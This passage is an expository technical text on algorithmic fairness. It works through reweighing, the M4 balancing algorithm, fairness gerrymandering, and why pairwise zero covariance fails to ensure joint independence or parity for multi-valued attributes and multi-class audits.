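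M4 finds the weights by passing through the data one example at a time. It keeps a price for violating each condition in each direction, and one more price, μ, for exceeding the average weight. For each example it does the following:

1. It computes how far the example pushes each condition up or down, less the tolerance. For an example with s = 1 and y = 1 and a target of 0.5, the push on the association condition is +0.5.
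2. It multiplies the pushes by their prices, adds μ, divides by the utility and subtracts the result from η. This is the example's weight, cut off at 0 and Q.
3. It raises the price of each condition that the weighted example pushes towards violation and lowers the others. The derivation keeps these prices between 0 and V.
4. It raises μ if the weight was above η and lowers it otherwise.

In the 100-person table, the net multiplier on the association condition converges to 2, so a ceiling of V = 1 leaves a gap. Once the multipliers have converged, the second step computes the weight of any new example from its attributes and utility alone. Examples with the same attributes and utility therefore get the same weight, as in reweighing.

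Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the optimum, and that the number of examples it needs grows at most with the fourth power of Qmc/η, where m is the number of sensitive attributes and c here is the number of outcomes. Doubling the number of outcomes could therefore require up to 16 times as many examples. They consider this fast, since m and c are usually small. Some earlier methods solve a linear programme over the dataset, which is impractical for billions of images. In their check, M4 balanced perceived gender and age while reducing the correlations of gender with occupation and with age.

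### Why M4 subsamples

An engineer can apply the weights by multiplying each example's loss by its weight, or by keeping each example with a probability equal to its weight. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues subsample in the second way, which requires a cap of Q = 1. They cite earlier evidence that subsampling tends to work better. The worry with weighting the loss is that a large network may fit every training example perfectly, in which case the weights don't change the optimum. They add that this worry is weaker for models that see billions of examples only a few times each. Choosing exactly which examples to keep is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), so they optimise the probabilities instead. Parity then holds on average over the random draws, and any one subsample can deviate slightly.

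Subsampling discards data. In the 100-person table, the largest subsample with groups of equal size and equal interview rates has 60 people: 10 with an interview and 20 without in each group. Kamiran and Calders also offer a sampling version of reweighing for algorithms that cannot use weights, but it duplicates examples in cells that are too small as well as removing some from cells that are too large. With the image data, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could keep 90% of the examples and still satisfy all their conditions, probably because most web images show nobody whose gender or occupation needs balancing.

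Google DeepMind has since applied this kind of filtering to SigLIP 2, a released family of image and text encoders (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). It trained them on a collection of 10 billion images, filtered to reduce representation and association bias.

### Parity under the weights only

All these methods guarantee parity in the weighted labels, but even a perfect model trained with the weights can violate parity on the unweighted population. Suppose the inputs completely determine the label, and a model learns this relation from the reweighed applicants. Its decisions then equal the labels, so its parity gap is zero under the weights but 0.4 on the original 100 people.

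According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), the reasoning behind reweighing is that if predictions approximate the labels, and the labels are independent of s in the training data, the predictions are likely to be independent of s after deployment. The perfect model is a counterexample unless the deployment population resembles the weighted one. Zhang and colleagues would accept that condition, since they regard the weighted distribution as the true one and the raw data as distorted. So they test their models on template sentences such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl", in which identity and label are independent by construction.

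Kamiran and Calders used a harder test, evaluating every model on unmodified data. On census records, the rates at which a decision tree predicted high incomes for men and women differed by 16.5 percentage points. Their most effective sampling scheme for that model, which duplicates and removes borderline cases first, cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. The training labels had no gap after sampling, so the remaining 3.3 points arose in going from the balanced data to the tree's decisions.

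Reweighing can close the gap in a way that harms one group. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a disease that affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority, with the minority making up a fifth of the population and every label correct. Reweighing gives an ill member of the minority a weight of about 0.79 and an ill member of the majority about 1.07. The minority's weights move further from 1 because the overall rate is close to the majority's. Reweighing improved the models' parity and the balance of missed cases between the groups. But about three quarters of the improvement in that balance came from missing more ill people in the minority, roughly 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy barely changed, so it would not have revealed the harm.

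The simulation assumes accurate labels, and Ionescu and colleagues point out that the conclusion can reverse if the labels are wrong. Doctors may under-record postpartum depression among women from ethnic minorities, who are less likely to be screened. The recorded rate would then be too low, and reweighing would partly correct it by giving the recorded cases more weight.

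## Counterexamples with several binary attributes

For one binary sensitive attribute and one binary outcome, demographic parity, zero covariance and independence are equivalent. Data on people usually record several sensitive attributes and several outcomes. Decorrelating each sensitive attribute from each outcome makes every such pair independent. This pairwise independence does not guarantee joint independence, in which the whole list of sensitive attributes is independent of the whole list of outcomes.

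### Parity for each attribute but not for their combinations

Suppose two sensitive attributes, s₁ and s₂, are independent of each other and each splits the population in half. A model gives a yes (y = 1) only to people whose two attributes differ:

| Group | Share of population | Rate of y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 | 25% | 0% |
| s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0 | 25% | 100% |
| s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 | 25% | 100% |
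| s₁ = 0, s₂ = 0 | 25% | 0% |

Half of the people with s₁ = 1 get a yes, and so do half of those with s₁ = 0. The same holds for s₂. Both parity gaps and both covariances are therefore zero, yet the two attributes together determine every decision.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, with race and gender as the attributes. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts half of each race and half of each gender. They named the problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to secure a result. The problem can arise without intent to discriminate.

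The hidden relation appears in the covariance between y and the product s₁s₂, which is 1 only for people with both attributes. Nobody in that group gets a yes, so the mean of s₁s₂y is 0. The means of s₁s₂ and y are 1/4 and 1/2, so the covariance is 0 − 1/4 × 1/2 = −1/8. Dividing this by the variance of s₁s₂, 3/16, gives a parity gap of −2/3, which is the yes rate of 0 in that group minus the rate of 2/3 among everyone else.

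With several outcomes, parity can hold for each outcome but fail for their combination, even when there is only one sensitive attribute. Suppose a company offers training to half of each group and promotion to half of each group. In the group s = 1, everyone gets exactly one of the two. In the group s = 0, half get both and half get neither. Each offer satisfies parity, but only members of the group s = 0 get both.

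### Counting the conditions

With m sensitive attributes and c outcomes, we can compute m × c pairwise covariances. For the attributes to be jointly independent of the outcomes, every product of attributes must have zero covariance with every product of outcomes. Two attributes have three such products (s₁, s₂ and s₁s₂). In general, m attributes have 2ᵐ − 1 products and c outcomes have 2ᶜ − 1, so joint independence requires (2ᵐ − 1)(2ᶜ − 1) covariances to be zero.

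| Sensitive attributes | Outcomes | Pairwise conditions | Conditions for joint independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | about 1.1 trillion |

These conditions are sufficient because any function of several binary variables is a constant plus a weighted sum of their products, just as any function of one binary variable has the form a + bs. If every product from one list is uncorrelated with every product from the other, then every function of one list is uncorrelated with every function of the other, so the lists are independent.

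The count also equals the number of free values left in the joint distribution once the distributions of the sensitive attributes and of the outcomes are fixed. A distribution over 2ᵐ⁺ᶜ cells has 2ᵐ⁺ᶜ − 1 free values. The sensitive attributes' distribution fixes 2ᵐ − 1 of them and the outcomes' distribution fixes 2ᶜ − 1, which leaves (2ᵐ − 1)(2ᶜ − 1). For a single pair this is 1, which is why one covariance was enough. M4, the algorithm for balancing image data, imposes only the pairwise conditions. No dataset could support the full list in the last row, although some measures, such as distance covariance, test the combined groups as a whole.

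Dai and colleagues get the same count by writing the logarithm of each cell's probability as a sum of interaction terms, one for each set of variables. Two lists are independent if and only if every term that involves variables from both lists is zero, and there are (2ᵐ − 1)(2ᶜ − 1) such terms. The paper's abstract is less precise than this theorem because it describes uncorrelated and independent components as equivalent, which is true of pairs but not of longer lists.

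Scutari makes the same mistake in a theorem. After correctly proving the result for two variables, Scutari claims that two lists of binary variables are independent if all the covariances between them are zero. The four-group table is a counterexample, with s₁ and s₂ as one list and y as the other. Scutari infers that the lists are independent because every pair is, but s₁ and s₂ can each be uninformative about y even when together they reveal it.

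The slip matters for Scutari's subject, the variability of learned networks. A network with three nodes has three possible links. Suppose an algorithm returns the empty network and each of the three two-link networks a quarter of the time. The links then have the same covariance matrix as they would if all eight possible networks were equally common, so a measure of variability based on that matrix has the same value in both cases.

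### Auditing a class of subgroups

Demanding parity in every conceivable subgroup would be too much. Any imperfect classifier, as Kearns and colleagues point out, is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. They instead fix a class of subgroups in advance, such as all combinations of attribute values. Facebook's hate-speech policy, one of their examples, protected groups of this kind, including black women. For each subgroup in the class they require

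share of the subgroup × |rate in the subgroup − overall rate| ≤ tolerance

The second step of the algebraic proof shows that the left-hand side is the absolute covariance between subgroup membership and the decision. The remedy for gerrymandering therefore limits this covariance for many groups at once, which still allows large gaps for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.005, a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population can have a rate 50 percentage points below the average.

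Kearns and colleagues argue that weighting by group size is statistically necessary because rates in tiny groups can't be estimated reliably. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that it leaves minorities unprotected. Their measure compares the best-treated and worst-treated groups regardless of size, which makes estimation much harder. Ten binary attributes define 1,024 groups and twenty define about a million, so some groups will have no members in the data. One known fix adds a small artificial count to every combination of group and decision. A group with no data then appears to receive each decision equally often, so the audit misses it if it is the worst-treated group.

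Molina and Loiseau also prove that auditing each sensitive attribute separately is enough when the attributes are mutually independent, both in the whole population and among people who receive the same decision. The largest disparity between combined groups is then at most the sum of the single-attribute disparities, where each disparity is the logarithm of a ratio of rates. If five attributes each have a ratio of at most 1.1, the combined ratio is at most 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. If every single-attribute disparity is zero, so is the combined one. In the gerrymandered example, the two attributes are independent in the whole population but not among the people the classifier accepts, for whom they always differ. Molina and Loiseau consider these conditions too strong to expect in real data.

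Auditing a large class of subgroups means searching for the worst one. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to learning to predict the model's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. The four-cell table shows why. If half of all decisions are yes and membership in a subgroup has covariance c with the decision, then guessing yes for members and no for everyone else is correct with probability 1/2 + 2c. In the four-group example, the subgroup whose attributes differ has a covariance of 1/4, so membership predicts every decision correctly.

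This learning problem is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple classes, but ordinary learning algorithms often work well enough in practice. Kearns and colleagues use one in a training loop that alternates between two steps. An auditing algorithm finds the worst subgroup for the models trained so far, then a learning algorithm trains another model with a penalty for the subgroups already found.

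The paper's auditing algorithm uses linear regression. In the four-group example, the covariances are zero, so a linear regression of y on s₁ and s₂ has slopes of zero. The audit would therefore not detect the problem in the classifier that motivated it. Adding the product s₁s₂ to the regression would expose the problem.

### From separate annotations to a merged label

The argument for how M4 should treat uncertain annotations also includes the step from pairs to lists. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues annotate each image with a classifier and its caption by searching for matching words. Each example therefore has two annotations of perceived gender and two of occupation. Either source can be incomplete. For example, one caption mentions archery but not the archer's gender, which the image classifier detects.

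They decorrelate each gender annotation from each occupation annotation, four pairs in all for one gender category and one occupation. The alternative is to merge the annotations first, so that an attribute counts as present if either source detects it. They argue that their approach gives a stronger guarantee, in two steps:

1. The annotations are binary, so zero correlations imply independence.
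2. The data-processing inequality extends this independence to the merged labels.

By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a variable computed from a list S alone and another computed from a list Y alone cannot share more information than S and Y do. If S and Y share none, the two computed variables are independent. Merging two annotations from the same list with "or" is one such computation.

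Alabdulmohsin and colleagues illustrate the danger of merging with eight invented examples:

| Example | s (image) | y (image) | s (text) | y (text) | s (either) | y (either) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
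| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The merged labels satisfy parity, since y is 1 for two of the four examples in each group. But the image annotations have a parity gap of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.58, and the text annotations have a gap of −0.6 and a correlation of −0.60. The models process images and captions in separate networks, so each network would train on correlated data even though the merged labels are balanced.

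This proves that parity in the merged labels does not imply parity in the separate annotations. The claimed guarantee runs in the other direction, and it fails. The data-processing inequality needs joint independence, but decorrelating the pairs supplies only pairwise independence. A counterexample, which does not come from the paper, uses the four-group table again. Let the two gender annotations be independent of each other, each equal to 1 half of the time, and let both occupation annotations be 1 only when the gender annotations differ:

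| Share of examples | s (image) | s (text) | y (image) and y (text) | s (either) | y (either) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four covariances between gender and occupation annotations are zero. But the merged gender label is 1 in the first three rows, where two thirds of the examples have the occupation, and 0 in the last row, where none do. The merged labels therefore have a parity gap of 2/3.

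Real annotations of the same person's gender agree far more often than independent coin tosses would, which limits how large the gap can be. Suppose two annotations disagree on a share d of the examples, equally often in each direction, and the remaining examples are split evenly between both 1 and both 0. If the occupation appears in exactly the examples where they disagree, the four covariances are still zero and the merged labels have a gap of 2d/(1 + d). The gap is 0.18 if the annotations disagree on 10% of examples and 0.04 if they disagree on 2%.

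A simple fix is to add the merged gender label as a third sensitive attribute and the merged occupation label as a third outcome, then decorrelate all nine attribute-outcome pairs. The merged label equals the sum of the two annotations minus their product, so these nine conditions are equivalent to the nine that joint independence requires. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could not have noticed the problem when they checked the algorithm, because they used merged labels throughout. The error affects the guarantee they state, but not the biases they measured in trained models.

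### Parity overall but not within subgroups

A second attribute can also hide a disparity if nobody treats it as sensitive. Suppose a company has two offices of equal size, and half of the applicants at each belong to the group s = 1:

| | Interview rate, s = 1 | Interview rate, s = 0 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Second office | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.15 |
| Company | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

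This is a milder version of the four-group example, with the office in place of s₂. The disparities cancel because they point in opposite directions.

They can also disappear when they all point the same way. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give a hypothetical bank that approves half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants:

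| Income | Approval rate, men | Approval rate, women | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

At every level of income, women's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower than men's. The overall rates match only because the women who apply have higher incomes than the men. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that the bank appears to discriminate against women if applicants with the same income are equally qualified.

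They therefore study conditional demographic parity, which requires the decision to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same value of a legitimate feature, here income. It does not imply ordinary parity. If the bank approved 70%, 50% and 30% of applicants at the three income levels regardless of sex, it would satisfy conditional parity but approve 40% of men and 60% of women. Deciding which features are legitimate is a value judgement, and Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on a proxy for the protected group may hide a disparity.

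If the subgroups are known, an engineer can control the covariance in each of them. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* does so with one condition for each subgroup k:

|average of (s − ρₖ) × h over the subgroup| ≤ ε

h is each person's probability of a yes, and ρₖ is the share of the subgroup with s = 1. The condition is linear in the decisions, so the paper's algorithm can enforce it. The usual caution about small groups applies within each subgroup.

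A similar problem affects DCFR, an earlier method for conditional parity. It adds a penalty during training that is zero when the model's internal representation is independent of the sensitive attribute at each level of the legitimate feature. Ghassemi and colleagues prove that the penalty equals the average of

max(0, P(s = 1 | representation, feature) − P(s = 1 | feature))

and that it guarantees conditional parity only at exactly zero. A small value can accompany a large disparity, and more so when the groups are unequal in size. If the representation is simply a yes/no decision, the formula reduces to the average absolute covariance within the levels, so the reason is again the factor p(1 − p). Suppose one level contains 10% of all applicants and a tenth of them are women. A gap of 50 percentage points at that level adds only 0.0045 to the penalty. Ghassemi and colleagues instead penalize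 the distance between the two groups' outputs at each level, and one version of their method counts every level equally, however few people it contains.

### Subgroups that nobody has specified

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic use a lower bound to prove their impossibility result, that a deterministic model cannot in general avoid disparities under every division of the population. Let x be a person's inputs, p the overall share with s = 1, and r the share of people who get a yes. Some division of the population into two parts then has an average absolute covariance of at least

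½ × average of |P(s = 1 | x) − p| × min(r, 1 − r)

The proof constructs the division. The first part contains the people with a yes whose inputs make s = 1 more likely than average and the people with a no whose inputs do not. Everyone else belongs to the second part.

In the balanced version of the 100 job applicants, 20 of the 50 people in each group get an interview. If the inputs reveal each person's group, the first part contains the 20 people with s = 1 who got an interview and the 30 with s = 0 who did not. Its interview rates are 100% for s = 1 and 0% for s = 0, and the second part's rates are the reverse. The covariances are 0.24 and −0.24, well above the bound of 0.1 in absolute value.

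The decisions themselves define these two parts, so nobody would name them in advance. This does not mean that a balanced model must treat some office or age group unfairly. The result also depends on the model being deterministic. A lottery that ignores qualifications and gives every applicant a 40% chance of an interview has zero expected covariance in every subgroup that the inputs can define.

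### How often gerrymandering occurs

A constructed example can refute a guarantee without showing how often real decisions resemble it. The four-group example depends on an exact balance that real data rarely have. But an algorithm optimized for accuracy and constrained only to keep single-attribute gaps small may shift disparities into combinations of attributes that nobody measures.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether this happens. They trained linear classifiers on four datasets with constraints on each sensitive attribute separately, then searched for subgroups that the classifiers treated differently. They compared false positive rates, the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, so the results apply to demographic parity only by analogy. They also measured everything on the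 training data, and their search could miss the worst subgroup.

On three of the four datasets, the single-attribute constraints left much more subgroup unfairness than the team's subgroup algorithm did. On data about violent crime in American communities, an unconstrained classifier had a size-weighted disparity of 0.026, equivalent to a difference of 26 percentage points for a subgroup containing a tenth of the population. The subgroup algorithm reduced this to less than 0.005 but raised the error rate from 12% to 16%.

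The exception was a dataset of law students, where constraining each attribute separately worked almost as well. Having only four sensitive attributes doesn't seem to explain this result, because the single-attribute constraints did considerably worse on the Adult census data, which had three. On a dataset of 396 school students, tightening those constraints had no consistent effect on subgroup unfairness.

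## Proofs and counterexamples for attributes with more than two values

Race, marital status and exam grades usually have more than two values. A programmer can still store them as numbers and compute a covariance, but the result depends on the numbers chosen, and a covariance of zero no longer guarantees demographic parity.

### Group numbers without meaning

Suppose a company's applicants come from three groups of equal size:

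| Group | Interview rate | Number in coding 1 | Number in coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |

In coding 1, the group number s has a mean of 2 and the outcome y has a mean of 0.3. The mean of s × y is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2)/3 = 0.6, so the covariance is 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. Yet group B's interview rate is 30 percentage points higher than the rate in the other two groups. Coding 2 swaps the numbers assigned to groups B and C, which raises the covariance to 0.1 without changing any decisions.

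The covariance is zero because two disparities cancel. In coding 1, s equals 1, plus 1 if the person is in B or C, plus another 1 if the person is in C. The covariance of y with s is therefore the sum of its covariance with the yes/no variable for being in B or C, which is 1/30, and its covariance with the one for being in C, which is −1/30.

Ohira (2018) proved in *On Statistical Independence and No-Correlation for a Pair of Random Variables* that zero covariance implies independence when both variables have only two values, whichever numbers represent them. With three groups and a yes/no outcome, if no group's rate of yes outcomes equals the overall rate, one can make the covariance zero by numbering two of the groups 0 and 1 and solving for the third number, even though the outcome depends on the group.

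Two variables can have zero covariance even when one completely determines the other. In *Rényi 100*, Arató and colleagues report a theorem that almost any variable with more than three values can be renumbered, one to one, so that the result is uncorrelated with the original. For example, suppose a firm has four equally sized groups numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, and puts everyone in them on pay grades 2, 4, 1 and 3 respectively. Group then determines pay grade exactly, but the covariance of the two numbers is zero.

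Luo and colleagues conclude that ordinary covariance does not apply to attributes with more than two values, because the numbers assigned to the groups are arbitrary.

### Indicator coding and the number of conditions

The usual fix is indicator coding, which replaces an attribute with K values by K yes/no variables, one for each value. If group k has share pₖ and rate rₖ, and r is the overall rate, the covariance of its indicator with a yes/no outcome y is pₖ(rₖ − r). If all K covariances are zero, every group has the overall rate, which for a yes/no outcome means that the attribute and y are independent. It is enough to check K − 1 of the covariances, because everyone belongs to exactly one group, so the indicators add up to 1 and their covariances with y add up to 0.

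An outcome with L values needs indicators too. The covariance between a group's indicator and an outcome's indicator is the share of people in that cell of the table minus the product of its row and column shares. Independence requires all K × L of these deviations to be zero, but (K − 1)(L − 1) conditions suffice:

1. The cells in each row add up to the row's share, so the deviations in each row add up to zero. The same is true of each column.
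2. Suppose the deviations are zero everywhere outside the last row and the last column. That is (K − 1)(L − 1) cells.
3. Each row except the last now has only one deviation left, in the last column, and it must be zero for the row to add up.
4. Each column then has only one deviation left, in the last row, and it must be zero for the column to add up.

Suppose the two variables take r and c values, and every value occurs. With the marginals fixed, fewer than (r − 1)(c − 1) linear conditions on the deviations from independence cannot guarantee independence, because some non-zero pattern of deviations satisfies them all. Adding a small enough multiple of that pattern to the independent table keeps every cell non-negative and gives a valid table in which the variables are dependent.

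Independence requires two conditions for three groups and a yes/no outcome, and 12 for five groups and four outcomes. The formula also covers lists of binary attributes, because m attributes define 2ᵐ combined groups and c binary outcomes define 2ᶜ combined outcomes. The number of conditions equals the degrees of freedom of the chi-square test for a K × L table.

Ordered attributes such as age bands can instead be split into yes/no variables, one for each boundary between neighbouring values. *Bergsma–Dassios Sign Covariance Characterises Independence for Arbitrary Real-Valued Bivariate Laws* (2026) uses such splits in a proof about a rank-based measure of dependence. Again there are (K − 1)(L − 1) covariances, and at least one is non-zero if the original variables are dependent. In the three-group example, they are the 1/30 and −1/30 that cancelled when added.

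### Powers instead of indicators

Bisgaard and Sasvári (2006) proved in *When does E(Xᵏ·Yˡ)=E(Xᵏ)·E(Yˡ) imply independence?* that two variables are independent if every positive power of one is uncorrelated with every positive power of the other, provided that the averages of each variable's powers determine its distribution. This condition always holds for variables with finitely many values.

For attributes with more than two values, the infinite list of conditions also reduces to a finite one. A polynomial of degree K − 1 can pass through any K points, so each of the K indicators is a constant plus a weighted sum of s, s², and so on, up to the power K − 1. It is therefore enough to check the covariances between the first K − 1 powers of s and the first L − 1 powers of y, which again makes (K − 1)(L − 1) covariances. In the three-group example, s has zero covariance with y, but s² has a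 covariance of −1/15 with y, which shows the disparity.

Checking that many pairs of powers are uncorrelated does not prove independence if the powers are poorly chosen. *Uncorrelatedness sets of discrete uniform distributions via Vandermonde-type determinants* (Turan, Ostrovska and Özban, 2018) studies pairs of variables, s and y, that each take the same three positive values equally often. Their joint table has four free numbers, and each uncorrelated pair of powers imposes one linear equation on them. If y is uncorrelated with two different powers of s, it is uncorrelated with all of them, but the variables can still be dependent.

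For example, suppose a firm gives its employees grades of 1, 2 or 3. In group A everyone gets a 2. In groups B and C, half get a 1 and half get a 3. The average grade is 2 in all three groups, so the grade y has zero covariance with every power of the group number s, yet nobody in group A gets a 3. Checking all four covariances of s and s² with y and y² would reveal the difference, because the average squared grade is 4 in group A and 5 in the others.

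Indicators are usually the better choice in practice because the covariance of two indicators measures how much a group is over-represented or under-represented in an outcome. The covariance of two squares has no such interpretation.

### How far apart two groups can be

Indicator coding settles whether parity holds, but the gaps it produces can understate how far apart two groups are. Suppose three equal groups have rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

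| Group | Its rate | Rate among everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The largest gap between one group and the rest is 0.6, but the gap between A and C is 0.8. Group B appears to be treated like everyone else, even though its rate differs by 0.4 from the rate of each other group.

The gap between one group and the rest can never exceed the largest gap between two groups, since the rate among the rest is an average of the other groups' rates. The largest gap between two groups is in turn at most 2 − pᵢ − pⱼ times the largest gap between one group and the rest, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Here that factor is 4/3, and 4/3 × 0.6 is exactly 0.8. If the groups with the highest and lowest rates are both tiny, the gap between them can be almost twice the largest gap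 between one group and the rest.

Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing groups in pairs. For groups i and j, they discard everyone else and define an indicator that is 0 for members of i and 1 for members of j. The binary identity then holds within the pair, and they write it as

gap = |covariance within the pair| × (2 + pᵢ/pⱼ + pⱼ/pᵢ)

The parity gap for many groups is the largest gap between any two of them. For groups A and C, the covariance within the pair is 0.2 and the multiplier is 4, so the gap between them is 0.8.

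One of their datasets records the marital status of about 195,000 Californians in five categories, which form ten pairs. Four zero covariances would establish exact parity, but finding the largest gap requires checking all ten pairs. The multiplier that converts a covariance into a gap is about 28 for married people, who make up 52% of the data, and widowed people, who make up 2%. It is 4 for widowed and separated people, who each make up 2%. A covariance of 0.001 therefore corresponds to a gap of about 2.8 percentage points in the first pair and 0.4 in the second.

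More groups also make it harder to certify that a gap is small. With two groups, the test used by Luo and colleagues needs one confidence interval for the difference in rates. With five, their adversary guesses which group a person belongs to, and they compute an interval for how often it makes each guess about members of each group, which gives 25 intervals. For each guess, they subtract the lowest lower limit from the highest upper limit, then take the largest result as the bound on the gap. For an overall confidence of 90%, each interval needs 99.6% confidence, so the intervals are wider and the bound is looser.

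### A bound from the summed squared covariances

Training a model to reduce the largest of ten pairwise gaps is awkward, because the worst pair can change from one step to the next. A sum of squared covariances changes smoothly. In the appendix to *FairSplit*, Shkabrii and colleagues prove that this sum limits the largest gap between any two groups:

largest gap ≤ C × √(sum of the squared covariances of y with the K group indicators)

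The constant C depends on the number of groups and on the shares a and b of the two smallest:

C = √( ((K − 1)(1/a² + 1/b²) + 2/(ab)) / K )

The proof takes four steps:

1. The absolute covariance for group k is tₖ = pₖ|rₖ − r|, so the group's rate differs from the overall rate by tₖ/pₖ.
2. The gap between groups i and j is therefore at most tᵢ/pᵢ + tⱼ/pⱼ.
3. All K covariances add up to zero. If tᵢ and tⱼ differ, the other K − 2 groups must offset at least the difference, which adds at least (tᵢ − tⱼ)²/(K − 2) to the sum of squares.
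4. For a given sum of squares, this limits how large tᵢ and tⱼ can be together. The largest possible value of tᵢ/pᵢ + tⱼ/pⱼ is C times the root of the sum, and it occurs when i and j are the two smallest groups.

With two groups, step 3 is unnecessary because the two covariances must have the same absolute value, |c|. If the groups have shares p and 1 − p, the square root of the sum of the squared covariances is √2 × |c|, and C is 1/(√2 × p(1 − p)). The bound is then |c|/(p(1 − p)), which is the binary identity.

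With three equal groups, C is about 4.24:

| Rates | Root of the summed squares | Bound | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.189 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The bound is exact for the rates 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 because two groups deviate from the average by equal amounts in opposite directions and the third is at the average. So no smaller constant would work for three equal groups. For the rates 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the bound is somewhat too high because B's deviation is twice as large as A's or C's.

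The four groups in the COMPAS data are unequal in size, and the two smallest have shares of 5% and 14.6%. C is about 20 for these groups, so the root of the summed squares would have to be below 0.0025 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05.

The lemma also covers outputs with several components, where the gap is the distance between two groups' average outputs. Shkabrii and colleagues apply it to the scores from which a model chooses a class. Equal average scores do not ensure that the model chooses each class equally often for both groups, so their theorem does not limit the gap in final decisions. Applying the lemma to indicators of the chosen class would limit that gap.

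### Outcomes reduced to one class against the rest

Auditors often reduce an outcome with several values to a yes/no question. Suppose a bank refuses 40% of applicants in each of two groups. In the group s = 1 it gives 50% a cheap loan and 10% an expensive one, and in the group s = 0 it gives 10% a cheap loan and 50% an expensive one. Auditors who compare only refusals with approvals find a gap of zero, although the gap for cheap loans is 0.4. With two groups and three outcomes, independence requires (2 − 1)(3 − 1) = 2 conditions, and this audit checks only one of them.

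Grazioso and colleagues measured how much such reductions distort audits of trained models. They used two datasets with three outcome classes each:

- The Adult census data, which they recoded into low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income. The sensitive attribute was sex.
- A dataset of students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated. The groups combined gender with whether the student was international.

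They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and averaged the results over ten test sets. Their reference measure is the largest gap for any class between any two groups. They compared it with two shortcuts. One keeps the three-class model but counts a single class against the other two in the audit. The other merges the classes before training, which produces a different, binary model. The gaps in demographic parity were:

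| Class counted as "yes" | Binary model | Three-class model, this class only | Three-class model, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: low income, low education | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.323 |
| Adult: low income, high education | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Adult: high income | 0.261 | 0.274 | 0.323 |
| Students: dropped out | 0.321 | 0.392 | 0.484 |
| Students: enrolled | 0.238 | 0.266 | 0.484 |
| Students: graduated | 0.454 | 0.414 | 0.484 |

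An auditor who looked only at the class with low income and low education would report a gap of 5 percentage points for a model whose largest gap is 32. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that one-against-the-rest audits are unreliable and agree with the full measure only in the rare case where the chosen class has the largest disparity.

For demographic parity, this overstates the difficulty. The reference measure is by definition the largest of the single-class gaps, so in any one test set at least one class matches it, and an auditor can find that class by checking all three. In the student data, no class's average gap reaches 0.484 only because the class with the largest gap varied between test sets. Averaging the largest gap from each test set then gives a higher figure than averaging each class's gaps separately. An auditor who chooses one class in advance and ignores the others can miss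 the largest gap.

Other fairness measures are less predictable when classes are merged. In the Adult data, the three-class model's accuracy differed between the sexes by 0.037, but merging the two low-income classes raised the difference to 0.125. Confusions between the merged classes now count as correct, which can improve one group's accuracy more than the other's. In the student data, a binary model for "enrolled" had an accuracy gap of 0.404, compared with 0.243 for the three-class model. Grazioso and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the small size of the enrolled class, about 18% of students. The binary model recognised 92% of the merged majority but only 42% of the enrolled students.

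These choices may have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, but, according to Grazioso and colleagues, the Act specifies neither the metrics nor the outcome categories. A provider could formally meet the requirement with a binary assessment that hides a disparity.

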